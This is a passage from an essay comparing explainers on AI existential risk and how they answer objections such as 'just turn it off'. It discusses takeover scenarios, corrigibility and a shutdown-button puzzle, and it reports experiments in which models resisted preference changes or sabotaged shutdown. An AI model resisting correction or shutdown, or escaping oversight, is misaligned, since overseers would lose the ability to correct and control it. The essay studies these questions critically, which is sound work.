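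They then consider implants that connect the brain to a computer. A screen already delivers information from the internet to the brain quickly, so an implant would have to do something harder, such as fitting new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills. Scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores these. Even if an implant let someone control ten computers by thought, an AI might control a million and do so ten thousand times faster.

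Their "No" applies only to a race between human enhancement and "unrestrained" AI progress. They still want people to become more intelligent, because smarter humans might find a way out of the danger, and they refer readers to chapter 13. If governments stopped AI progress, as the book proposes, human enhancement would have time to develop.

Other answers discuss how Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book. Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable that takes over the world, and *One Extinction Scenario* says that this story isn't a prediction. They point out that a story can be plausible at every step and still be very unlikely as a whole. For example, ten independent steps that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all happening. They believe that most other paths lead to the same outcome, but the story can't show this, so readers have to rely on the other chapters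 for that claim. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* explains that the last part of the story was meant partly to convey what is at stake. Readers who doubt the tiny machines in it can follow a link to a longer discussion under chapter 6.

They are also open about views that may lose them support. In *Are you anti-technology?*, they generally credit science and progress with making the world better, and say they aren't mentioning this "to win your favor". They make an exception for AI because they think its makers are gambling with the whole human species, not just their own lives or their customers'.

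### What the Lawfare reviewer found unsettled

In *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed the site among the references for its video about the book. Jakub Kraus (2025) called the online resources extensive and quoted several answers in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security publication Lawfare. But he thought the book's authors had failed to settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

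On the first question, the book compares alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers. Kraus credited the authors with acknowledging online that some other comparisons make alignment look easier. Their online reply is that nuclear weapons, unlike a superintelligence, can't copy or improve themselves and aren't smarter than humanity. Kraus objected that this is just another analogy, and that someone could equally say that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives and AI from fairly harmless chat assistants.

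Kraus also doubted their reply to people who hope that AI will help solve alignment. They say online that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Kraus called this claim rather bold. He found it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to offer useful ideas and safe enough not to kill anyone.

On the second question, Kraus suggested that billions of other AI agents might stop a single one from taking over. The authors' online answer is that people wouldn't know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate and leave humans out. Kraus replied that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent such widespread collusion. Both arguments depend on how hard alignment is, so the online answer gives a doubter no independent reason to change their mind.

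The third question produced the sharpest disagreement. Many researchers hope to make each generation of AI safe with help from the one before. Yudkowsky and Soares reply online that an AI weak enough to test safely is in "a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare this to testing a spacecraft on Earth, which can't guarantee that it will survive near Mars. Kraus asked why they expect such a clear divide. Without a sudden jump in ability, each step might be small enough for the earlier lessons to still apply.

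### Would an AI with many goals want everything?

Another reviewer, who had a background in social science and national security and little knowledge of AI risk, consulted the site as well as the book. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, the reviewer accepted that AI may develop strange goals but asked why it would pursue them without limit. The reviewer argued that people rarely maximise anything because their many goals conflict. For example, the reviewer would happily wipe out the mosquitoes in the back yard but doesn't spray because the poison would also kill butterflies and fireflies.

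Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to answer this online. They wrote that even if an AI could mostly satisfy its goals with the energy from one nuclear power plant, a single goal that is never fully satisfied would make it want all the universe's remaining resources.

That counts against the idea that an AI would eventually have enough. If each extra power plant adds something to the one open-ended goal and doesn't affect the AI's other goals, building it is better than not building it. This holds even with diminishing returns, as long as the gain stays above zero.

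The reviewer's point, though, was about goals that conflict. If the extra plant adds one unit to the open-ended goal but takes two units from the others, the AI won't build it. The online answer covers only goals that can be fully satisfied, so it doesn't answer the objection.

The mosquito example also offers little reassurance. The mosquitoes survive because the reviewer cares about other insects that the same spray would kill. An AI's conflicting goals would protect humans in the same way only if harming humans would damage something the AI cared about. The reviewer noticed another weakness, that a superintelligence might invent a spray that kills only mosquitoes. The reviewer's remaining suggestion, that "a little bit of alignment may go a long way", is close to what AI Safety Info conceded about its orange-peeling robot.

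The same reviewer asked why an AI would want to survive and "just couldn't find an argument about the issue at all", despite being a careful reader who had used both the book and the site. The usual answer, the argument about instrumental goals, is one of the oldest in the field. Sorting answers by chapter suits someone who has just finished the chapter, but a person who starts with a question has to guess which chapter it belongs to.

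### Judging the book without the answers

Clara Collier complained in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, that a fast takeoff was essential to the authors' case but received only two sentences in the introduction. The review didn't mention the website. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, repeatedly quoted or linked to the online answers in his reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025).

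Some of the quotations filled real gaps. Collier had written that mainstream safety groups thought the book's plan to monitor anyone with more than eight top AI chips would "tank the global economy". Harms quoted an online passage saying that such chips cost about $30,000 each and run in data centres, so few individuals would notice the rules, and that everyone could keep using existing chatbots. The passage addresses the burden of monitoring better than the loss of investment if AI development stopped. Harms accepted that Nvidia's share price would fall, but didn't think this would make people poorer in the ordinary sense.

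Collier also thought the authors assumed that a single AI would come to dominate, but Harms quoted their online statement that this "seems like a hard call". Someone who read only the review would think the authors were more certain about this than they are.

But it was fair of Collier to judge the book alone, since its authors say it contains the entire core argument. If that argument needs a fast takeoff, the book should defend that assumption itself rather than leave it to a web page. Harms said the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth, which people would have only one chance to deflect even if they had plenty of experience with spacecraft. The comparison explains why a failure would be final, but not how much the earlier experience would help, which is what Collier and Kraus wanted to know.

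Collier replied in the comments, agreeing that she had made Yudkowsky and Soares's view of takeoff sound too extreme. She still thought their story required a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. She said she would have accepted a book arguing for an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die, but objected that they had promised to show that everyone would.

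## How question-and-answer explainers differ from essays

Harms could answer Collier by quoting single web passages because Yudkowsky and Soares had written each one for people with a particular question. An essay is harder to excerpt, but someone who reads it in order sees each premise before the claim that depends on it. The difference is clear in responses to an objection that nearly every explainer addresses, that people could just turn off an AI if it starts to misbehave.

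Alexander discusses whether people could just turn an AI off in question 5.1 of the *Superintelligence FAQ*, and Bengio does so in question 15 of his FAQ. Volunteers wrote a separate short article on it for AISafety.info, *Why can't we just turn the AI off*. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a much longer web page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, covers the more technical question of whether an AI would let its makers shut it down or change its goals. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, an essay primer updated in 2026, argues its case in five steps and then replies to ten objections, the eighth of which is that we could unplug the AI.

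| Reply | What the reader must already accept | Approximate words | Support it offers | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | A superintelligence with an open-ended goal is trying to take over | 285 | The pi example and an argument about shared subgoals | Whether tests on weaker AI would help |
| Bengio | Superhuman AI is possible | 130 | A list of obstacles and a link | Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms |
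| AISafety.info | The AI pursues goals and is very capable | 270 | A comparison with a parent | A choice of related questions |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect that goal | Over 2,000 | A mathematical puzzle, workshops and one experiment | A longer discussion of why intelligent systems resist correction |
| 80,000 Hours | The five steps of the essay | 305 | Google's servers, computer viruses and a test of an OpenAI model | Whether developers could seal the AI off |

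### What each reply leaves to other pages

An off switch can fail because nobody presses it in time, or because the AI stops people from pressing it. The AI would need both a reason to stop them and the ability to do so. Each reply focuses on part of this and relies on other pages for the rest.

Alexander concentrates on why a superintelligence would resist. He returns to his pi-calculating machine, which would resist being turned off because it would then calculate no digits at all. He adds the general argument about instrumental goals, which he credits to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. On whether a superintelligence could resist, he refers back to part 3 and concedes that a safely contained one couldn't do much to prevent reprogramming. His reply opens with a flat "No", but that answer depends on his earlier argument that containment will fail.

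Anyone who goes straight to 5.1 also misses the distinction in part 4 between closed-ended and open-ended goals. Alexander calls "find the first one hundred digits of pi" closed-ended because it has a clear endpoint, whereas finding as many digits as possible within a year is open-ended. A machine with the closed-ended goal has little reason to care if someone turns it off after it has printed the hundred digits. By the end of 5.1, Alexander refers only to "a simple goal like 'calculate digits of pi'", so a newcomer might think the argument applies equally to both kinds of goal.

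AISafety.info explains the same motive without the earlier pages. Its example is a parent who doesn't value their own life but would still resist a killer, because a dead parent can't protect a child. This is probably the easiest version for a newcomer to follow. But the site's only claim about ability is that an AI "smart and capable enough to resist" may be difficult to switch off, which is true by definition. A footnote mentions that an AI might escape through the internet, copy itself or hide its intentions, but doesn't say how likely it is to manage any of these.

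Bengio's reply relies on the fewest assumptions, because people might fail to unplug even an AI that had no wish to survive. He takes five obstacles from an overview by Oliver Sourbut. The AI may gain power too fast, or too quietly for anyone to notice. It may have backup copies, or spread copies of itself or of something harmful such as a computer virus. Some people may depend on its services so much that they oppose turning it off. The sceptic had said "If we realize it is dangerous", and the first two obstacles are reasons people might not realise in time. But Bengio gives no examples, so a sceptic who wants more than a list has to read Sourbut's overview.

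80,000 Hours gives two examples of systems that are hard to shut down. Google has millions of servers in dozens of locations, and now that it has paid for the software, they are cheap and profitable to run. Even if Google could decide to shut them all down, it probably wouldn't. Computer viruses that spread on their own are also very hard to get rid of. Neither example depends on a machine having desires. The Google example is weaker than it looks, though, because a company would have more reason to shut down a service that was clearly about to kill people.

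### Why not build an AI that accepts the switch?

A doubter who accepts all this may still suggest programming the AI not to mind being corrected. AISafety.info addresses this in one paragraph, which defines corrigibility as working with human attempts to correct the system and says nobody yet knows how to achieve it for a goal-directed AI, even in simple cases. It concedes in a footnote that a calculator is perfectly corrigible and that some modern language models arguably are too.

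Yudkowsky and Soares take more than 2,000 words to show why it is difficult to build an AI that lets people shut it down with a button. They imagine an AI that scores every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected score. Until someone presses the button, it uses a rule called U1, which rewards following instructions. Afterwards it should use U2, which rewards shutting down with as few side effects as possible. If a programmer just adds code that swaps the rules, the AI has reason to delete that code or keep people away from the button, because while it still uses U1, it expects the swap to lower its U1 score.

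A better proposal is a single rule, V, which equals U1 in futures where nobody has pressed the button and U2 in futures where somebody has. The AI then has no reason to delete anything, but its score still depends on whether somebody presses the button. If it expects to score 10 by working and 6 by shutting down, it will try to stop people from pressing the button. If a setback reduces the 10 to 4, it will have a reason to get them to press it, and may frighten them into doing so. Rescaling U2 so that shutting down also scores 10 makes the AI indifferent at first, but after the same setback working scores only 4, so the AI again has a reason to get the button pressed.

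MIRI took this problem to workshops whose participants included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a really good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares say that far more work has gone into string theory, so this is only weak evidence that no such solution exists. They also compare the problem to a physics exercise with a perfectly smooth slope, because real AI systems don't have scoring rules that programmers can set as they like. As evidence from a real system, they cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed.

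This answer's continuous reasoning is as demanding as that of most essays. It can be this demanding because readers can follow the book without it. But it doesn't establish that a machine trying to protect itself would succeed. *Resources for Chapter 6*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves the question "How could AI beat humanity in a fight?" to the printed chapter.

### Reading one answer or the whole case

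In its reply to the idea that we could just unplug a dangerous AI, 80,000 Hours cites OpenAI's o3, a model that sometimes tried to sabotage attempts to shut it down. Zershaaneh, who works there, has explained that the organisation's 2022 article was mostly theoretical and that its replacement added recent experiments. But people dispute what such experiments show. A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* pointed out that when Neel Nanda investigated shutdown tests by Palisade Research, he found that the models were basically confused about what they were supposed to do. If so, clearer instructions might solve the problem, and the tests wouldn't show an AI protecting its goals.

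The essay contains a similar caution, but much earlier. 80,000 Hours warns that a test may overstate the danger because the scenario confuses the AI or leaves it no good options. It also says it has seen no substantial evidence of AI systems systematically trying to undermine human control. These warnings come before the o3 example, so a reader who uses the contents list to go straight to the section on unplugging misses them.

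The next answer, on keeping an AI in a sealed-off "sandbox", refers to "Mythos Preview's sandwich email", which makes sense only to people who have read the opening. The opening describes the safety researcher Sam Bowman eating a sandwich in a park when an Anthropic model gets out of its sandbox and emails him, as a tester had told it to.

*The Problem*, a 2025 essay by MIRI with no separate list of objections, is even harder to use for looking up one question. MIRI describes how the chess program Stockfish changes its plans when an opponent blocks them but keeps trying to win, then argues in about 90 words that a powerful goal-directed AI would treat a shutdown as another obstacle. Two sections later, MIRI adds that shutting AI down will become more expensive as the economy comes to depend on it. In the last section, MIRI proposes an "off switch", a system for tracking AI hardware and confining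 advanced work to monitored sites so that governments could halt it. Returning to the subject lets MIRI move from answering an objection to proposing a policy. But the shutdown argument has no heading, and a reader who searches the essay for "off switch" will find the policy instead.

A short answer is much easier than an essay to send to someone during an argument. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Couldn't we just turn AGI off* is about 130 words long, while his essay *Keep The Future Human* takes two to three hours to read. In the short answer, he writes that today's systems, in the right circumstances, "consistently" deceive people, try to escape and try to avoid shutdown. He has no room to describe those circumstances, which a careful sceptic would ask about.

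The AISafety.info team wanted the advantages of both formats for its longer introduction, so it designed each of the 14 articles to be shared and read on its own. Reading all 14 takes between 42 and 70 minutes. The site's answer about the off switch takes about one minute, and the reader then decides what to open next. One of the related questions, "Aren't there some pretty easy ways to eliminate these potential problems?", has the same wording as question 5 in Alexander's Superintelligence FAQ, where it introduces the off switch instead of following the answer about it.

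A site like this also has to match many wordings to one answer. The working document for the off-switch article, *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, lists a slightly different question, "Could we program an AI to automatically shut down?", as an alternative wording. Someone who asks that may be thinking of a timer, which the article doesn't discuss, although the document links to a separate question about one.

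### Guessing what the reader thinks

Anyone who raises objections on readers' behalf will sometimes credit them with thoughts they don't have. In his essay for the 2016 experiment, Cantor described a machine that turns the world into paperclips. He wrote that it would surely realise this was a stupid use of the world's resources, then asked, "But why do you think that?", as if the reader had raised the objection.

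Rebecca Friedman stopped reading at that point. She wrote in a comment on Slate Star Codex that she had grown up on science fiction and had never expected an AI to think like a human. Her reaction was "I'm not five years old; of course I don't think that." She knew Cantor hadn't meant to insult anyone, but she felt patronised and had plenty of other things to read.

Cantor replied that he considered the orthogonality thesis the main obstacle to persuading people, and had assumed that the vast majority of readers would think an AI couldn't have such a stupid goal. He made a claim, raised the most common first objection, answered it, and did the same with the next claim. He thought this might work especially well on people who held the objection. But he agreed that it seemed rude to tell people what they were thinking, and called it a habit worth breaking.

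Friedman also disliked the academic practice of announcing what is coming. On this point Cantor defended himself, saying it let him state his assumptions, such as the orthogonality thesis, so that readers could see what his argument depended on. The short answers about the off switch would benefit from a sentence stating their assumptions.

Alexander included a similar doubt in his FAQ as question 4.1: wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough not to misunderstand people so badly? Friedman could have read that heading, seen that it wasn't her question and moved on. Listing a question implies only that some readers have it, so it is less presumptuous than writing "you think". Another commenter liked the FAQ because it covered many concerns that newcomers might have.

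But someone listing questions can still misjudge what readers would ask. Alexander's question 5.1 is about a pi-calculating machine that people have already caught trying to take over the world, which few doubters have in mind when they say "just turn it off". In the puzzle about U1 and U2, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the objections to a programmer who "hasn't quite thought through" the problem and a computer scientist who is "not quite thinking fast enough". The scientist's last suggestion is "[some other clever idea]", and they reply that it amounts to making the AI believe nobody can ever press the button. They explain in a note that they have seen this flaw in some people's proposals, but a reader with a different proposal can't tell whether it has the same flaw.

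### Making room for every doubt

When AISafety.info asked for comments on its new introductions, one reader recommended collapsible sections, which show only a title until someone clicks. The reader wrote that people's objections vary widely, so an article that answers all of them gets too long and people don't finish it, but leaving out someone's "pet objection" means that person won't be persuaded.

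The team agreed that the balance was hard to strike. They asked what the reader would collapse, whether the sections would work like long footnotes, whether links to other pages would do instead, and which websites did this well. The reader had no time to go through the articles, but thought collapsible sections were better than footnotes for longer material because people are more likely to notice and open them. A section's title also tells people that the article deals with their objection, even if they never read the reply. Footnotes suit details that most people can ignore. Links can work too, but they interrupt the reading more. But many people may open every collapsed section they see, so a link is better for a digression that most of them won't want.

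One reader cited BlueDot's Future of AI course and the writing of Holden Karnofsky, who often uses collapsible sections to recap earlier articles, as good examples. Someone else had experimented with "extreme amounts of folding" and asked whether it was too much. The reader thought it was too much for a general audience, though some people would love it.

Collapsible sections let an essay keep its order and still show doubters where to find their objection, but they don't reduce the amount of writing. 80,000 Hours answers ten objections and Bengio originally answered 22, while AI Safety Info has more than 300 articles. If every article were as long as the one about the off switch, together they would exceed 80,000 words, the length of a book. An essay with that many collapsible answers would become a website like AI Safety Info, where some readers lost track of which boxes they had opened.

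### Research on answering objections

Both formats assume that raising an objection and answering it is more persuasive than leaving it out. Researchers have tested this by comparing one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which mention the opposing view. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review, described in *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants. Outside advertising, two-sided messages that refuted the opposing view were more persuasive than one-sided ones, and people found them more credible. Two-sided messages that mentioned the opposing view but didn't refute it were less persuasive than one-sided ones.

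Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, had already found the same ranking with 17 different messages, so the ranking probably doesn't depend on a few well-written texts. It also fits Grace's small poll, where unanswered counterarguments seemed to backfire.

The advantage is likely to be small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to use a one-sided or two-sided message. The average correlation between the choice and persuasiveness was typically about 0.10. If half of all readers were persuaded, this would mean about 55% of those who read the better version and 45% of those who read the other. Results also varied so much that the version with the better average could easily do worse in a new study.

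If ratings in Alexander's experiment had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, a correlation of 0.10 would correspond to a difference of about half a point. He would probably have noticed a difference that large between his FAQ and one of the essays.

Studies of false beliefs have found much larger effects. The meta-analysis *Debunking* combined 52 samples with 6,878 people and found that corrections shifted beliefs by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations. But much of the misinformation's influence remained, and corrections worked less well when people had thought of their own reasons to believe it. Samin's chatbot asks doubters to make their case before they read the reply, and this finding might be a reason not to. But the conspiracy believers in the experiments by Costello and colleagues also explained their theories first, and the AI still changed many minds.

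Corrections address claims known to be false, but "people can just turn it off" is true of calculators and, so far, of ordinary chatbots. Experts disagree about whether it will be true of systems that don't exist yet. Research on two-sided messages is more relevant because it covers persuasion in general. But it distinguishes messages that refute an objection from messages that only mention it, and some of the best replies about the off switch do neither. For example, 80,000 Hours agrees that people should make sure they can unplug powerful AI but says it doesn't yet know how, which a sceptic could reasonably read as partly refuting the objection and partly conceding it.

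## How the answers age and how they are updated

Many answers in these explainers depend on when someone reads them. For example, people can still switch off an ordinary chatbot, but that may not stay true. A fact can go out of date, or an example can start to look quaint, while the argument behind it survives. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* is now ten years old. The table shows how six of its claims and the forecast in Bengio's 2023 FAQ look in December 2026.

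| Claim | The fact | The argument it supports | The example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs aren't as smart as rats | Out of date | Stronger | Out of date |
| No AI can pass a first-grade reading test | False now | Stronger | None |
| Scientists expect human-level AI by about 2040 | An old survey | Stronger, if recent forecasts are right | None |
| AI will speed up AI research | Has begun | Stronger, but the size of the effect is unknown | Out of date |
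| Three organisations study safety full-time | False now | Weaker | None |
| Computers take orders literally | False of language models | Partly out of date | Mostly out of date |
| Bengio: superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years | Still open | Holds | None |

### Rats, reading tests and 2040

In question 2 of the FAQ, a doubter says that AIs "aren't as smart as rats, let alone humans", and asks whether it's too early to worry. Alexander answered "Maybe." He agreed that AI had nothing like human flexibility, and added that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. Since then AI has performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a university programming contest, and in 2026 AI agents found a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. The question is now as dated as the answer, because few people would still word the doubt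 as Alexander did.

His invented IQ scales have aged in the same way. On both, AI would now be somewhere between a rat and a chimpanzee. In his story of a moderate takeoff, it would not reach the level of a young child until 2047. He meant these as illustrations, not forecasts, but they rest on the assumption that AI would overtake rats, chimpanzees and people in that order.

Progress has been much less orderly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. They chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and grouped them into families of four close variants. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. People tried only the 136 original questions and answered 90.8% correctly, but the researchers had already dropped questions that fewer than three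 out of four people could solve.

This isn't a reading test, and only three of the 136 families are about implied meaning or sarcasm. But the top nine models got between 83% and 97% of the text-only families right on all sixteen tries, four for each variant, so they would have little difficulty with a first-grade reading test.

The models are less dependable with pictures. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, visual mistakes caused 73% of wrong answers, and models from several companies failed to count the coffee mugs that had no steam rising from them. Across all families, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all sixteen tries 92.4% of the time. If its errors had been random, its 97.8% accuracy per try would have given only about 70% (0.978¹⁶), but it tended to miss the same few questions each time. Alexander's scale doesn't account for a system that can help solve a famous mathematical problem but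 also miscounts mugs.

He argued that AI's weakness in 2016 might give a false sense of safety. That argument looks stronger now, because in ten years AI went from failing at first-grade reading to doing research mathematics. But this progress doesn't show that AI will go the rest of the way to superintelligence in days or weeks.

Alexander cited a survey in which leading AI scientists "on average" expected human-level AI "as early as 2040", which is slightly odd wording because an average isn't an earliest date. Some recent forecasts are much earlier. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. But this forecast comes from a few people who study fast AI progress, so comparing it with the survey doesn't show how far the average scientist's view has moved.

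In the FAQ's last answer, Alexander gave a much vaguer date for superintelligence, "decades to centuries away". He argued that if it was centuries away, early safety research would waste little, and if it was close, the research would be vital. This argument has aged better than any of his dates because it holds for all of them. It is a weaker reason to spend large sums, because the waste would no longer be small.

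### AI research and the people who study safety

To explain how AI might speed up its own development, Alexander imagined a single AI as smart as Einstein that turns from physics to artificial intelligence, "an area very relevant to its own interests", and reprograms itself after each discovery. He wrote that an advance would bring only modest benefits below some critical level.

Companies have instead given AI research work to AI while it still makes elementary mistakes. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

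If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74). But Claude's share could keep growing. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. The feedback that Alexander described has begun, but without the lone genius in his account. Neither estimate shows whether each improvement will make the next one easier, which his 90-day explosion requires.

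The practical answer to question 6 of the FAQ may have aged worst. In it, Alexander named three organisations that worked on safety full-time: MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which he placed at MIT. The Oxford institute, which Bostrom directed, closed in 2024. MIRI has shifted its focus to "broad public communication", as a commenter under the FAQ put it when reporting MIRI's announcement. METR, Transluce and the UK AI Security Institute, which now work on safety, didn't exist when Alexander wrote the FAQ.

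He also described a field with "only a few dozen researchers and a few million dollars in funding". The Survival and Flourishing Fund alone expected its main 2026 round to distribute more than $63 million, though not all of that is for AI. Alexander wanted more people to help partly because so few were, and that reason is now weaker. The answer ends with links to the three groups, so readers who want to learn more are sent first to an institute that no longer exists.

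### Bengio's range

In June 2023 Bengio was 95% confident that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away, or between mid-2028 and mid-2043. He had previously expected it in 20 to 100 years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. His forecast is still open, and so far it could have failed only if superhuman AI had arrived before mid-2028.

If Bengio divided the remaining 5% evenly, he gave superhuman AI a 2.5% chance of arriving before mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's lowest estimate for the period before 2028 is fourteen times as high. The project's standard is also stricter, because Bengio's "superhuman" AI only has to outperform people on "a vast array of tasks". He didn't say how many tasks that is, so someone could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify.

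Bengio's argument has aged better than his definition. He told the sceptic that AI still lacked slow, deliberate reasoning but that several groups were working on it, and asked, "What if they pan out in the next few years?" Models now reason at length before they answer, so much of what he thought was missing has arrived, though it helps far more with mathematics and algorithms than with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of mathematical and algorithmic families it got right every time fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while the share for vision fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

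Both writers also used relative dates. A reader in 2026 who doesn't notice when Bengio wrote "5 to 20 years" may take it to mean 2031 to 2046. Alexander's FAQ still says that Google bought DeepMind "two years ago". Calendar years would have avoided both problems.

### When a machine takes orders literally

The answers about cancer and nuclear missiles are harder to judge, because people disagree about whether Alexander was warning that a machine won't understand what people mean by an order, or that it will understand and do something else. Language models have largely removed the first worry. If you ask a current chatbot whether killing everyone is an acceptable cure for cancer, it will say no and explain why.

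In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should have made people at MIRI more optimistic. He agreed that they had never expected a superintelligence to be too stupid to understand human values. But he pointed to a separate task that MIRI had long treated as difficult, giving a machine an explicit way of telling good outcomes from bad ones that was detailed enough for the machine to pursue safely. Developers can now describe an outcome to a language model and get roughly the judgement a sensible person would give. Barnett concluded that a substantial part of the old problem was on its way to being solved, so alignment should look easier than it used to.

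Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger replied that an AI can know human values without having them. Yudkowsky distinguished between what an AI can predict and what it prefers, and said MIRI had always been concerned with the preferences. He compared a better grasp of values to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. The machine would need good bearings, but smoother ones would do little to solve the main problem. Bensinger had already argued in 2013, long before GPT-4, that a superintelligent genie could know what its owner meant and still not care.

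This answers people who think understanding is enough, but Barnett was asking whether one part of the problem had become easier. Even in Yudkowsky's comparison, the bearings are a real part of the machine, so the dispute is over how much of the difficulty they represent.

### What the FAQ's wording supports

Alexander's answers contain both versions of the warning, sometimes a few lines apart. In 4.1 of the FAQ, he wrote that a superintelligence "should be able to figure out" that people wouldn't like a cancer cure that destroyed the world, but would go ahead because it was following a command, not trying to please anyone. The comparison with contraception makes the same point, because people know what evolution "wanted" and use contraception anyway. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger defend this view.

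Two paragraphs later in 4.1, Alexander wrote that "computers do exactly what you tell them, with no common sense". In 5.3 he described a computer told not to kill as having "a rule it doesn't understand or appreciate", and thought it might struggle to decide whether releasing a deadly virus counts as killing. These claims about what computers understand are now wrong as descriptions of language models.

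In 5.4 he imagined telling the AI to "cure cancer the way that I, your programmer, want it to be cured". The AI responds by talking the programmer into wanting nuclear war. He explained, "Superintelligences do not have common sense unless we give it to them." Taken literally, this conflicts with the example, because an AI that persuasive must understand people extremely well. The explanation fits the example only if "common sense" means sharing human priorities as well as knowing what they are.

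Barnett's argument applies more directly to 5.6 and 6. Alexander wrote there that philosophers had failed to produce an account of morality "specific enough to enter into a computer", and listed specifying human values as a research problem. Developers have since avoided much of this problem by training models on enormous amounts of human writing, without settling the philosophy. The FAQ therefore supports both the MIRI reply about what a superintelligence would know and Barnett's argument about what its makers would find difficult. Citing only the contraception passage makes the FAQ look more up to date than it is.

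A commenter on the FAQ suggested shrinking an AI's reward exponentially as its action gets further in meaning from its goal, measured on a language model's numerical map of meanings. The idea sounds more practical now than it would have in 2016. "Nuke humanity" should be far from "cure cancer" on the map, so the method might rule it out. But an action's closeness to the goal doesn't show whether it is moral. Testing a drug on patients without their consent is very close to "cure cancer", while building a power station for the laboratory is further away and harmless.

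Someone replied that the early warnings assumed people would build intelligence entirely through reinforcement learning. They compared this to training an AI to cure cancer from human feedback "without even letting it learn language first". Developers instead teach an AI language first, but they still add reinforcement learning afterwards, so it can still learn the wrong lesson from a reward.

Current models also tend to make a mistake that is nearly the opposite of the one Alexander described. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues studied, a model accepted a false premise or solved a famous puzzle without noticing that a key detail had changed. An AI that followed instructions exactly as written would have noticed. Human ratings also teach models to please people, as Bengio pointed out, whereas the AI in 4.1 isn't trying to please them. A developer now has more reason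 to worry about an assistant that tells people what they want to hear than about one that takes orders so literally that it defeats their purpose.

### What is left of the older argument

Suppose a developer uses a language model to judge another system's plans, and the judge wrongly approves one disastrous plan in 10,000. Someone who submits ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of getting a disastrous one approved. A powerful system that searches through a million plans would find about a hundred that the judge wrongly approves. If some of these score higher than every honest plan, the system will choose one. A judge that works well on ordinary cases may therefore fail when a much more capable system is searching for its mistakes. Barnett didn't present his point as a complete solution, and this is a good reason not to treat it as one.

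It is also unclear what would count as good news. Someone on LessWrong imagined a robot, built between 2024 and 2029, that cleans a room well, breaks no vases, respects basic moral norms and lets its owner shut it down. They thought this would solve a substantial part of what people called the alignment problem in 2019, but doubted that everyone on the forum would say so. MIRI's side can answer that a robot with bad goals might behave well until it became powerful, as Alexander argued in 5.2. That is possible, but if neither understanding nor good behaviour counts as evidence, no test of a weaker system's behaviour could make the argument less convincing. People who hold this view should say in advance what evidence would change their minds, such as the ability to read an AI's goals from its internal workings.

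The newer version of the argument doesn't need a literal order. According to *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the central concern of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards in training but could lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system or an unfamiliar situation. The essay grants that the concern "has real force" but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability that could help with safety research.

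An updated answer 4.1 could therefore keep the contraception comparison and drop the sentence about computers having no common sense. It would also need a new example, in which training has given an AI a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. But the old example, a machine that cures cancer by killing the patients, is easier to remember because it is easy to picture. A complicated mix of drives is hard to picture, and checking whether an AI has one is even harder.

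### Notes on a frozen text

The LessWrong copy of the FAQ has two editor's notes. The first, at the top, says the text is several years out of date and leaves out "modern systems like GPT-4", but is "still a solid layman's introduction". The second, under question 2, says GPT-4 can program, write poetry and play chess, and beats 89% of people on the SAT, LSAT and bar exam. Both notes now need updating too, because OpenAI has newer models. The one that did best in the tests by Kelly and colleagues was GPT-6.2 Astra.

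Notes like these take an editor a few minutes, and they preserve Alexander's original claims, so anyone can check how well his claims have held up. But they correct very little. A reader who goes straight to 4.1 sees only the general warning at the top and finds no note about language models in the section where one would matter most. The survey date and the list of organisations have no notes either.

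Small mistakes survive too, since nobody has to repair a frozen text. Alexander dated AlphaGo's victory to April in one answer and to March in another. The comments still contain two readers' corrections of his typing errors and the correction about petaflops. One of the typing errors, "Now we get still get computers", is still in the text.

### Writing a successor

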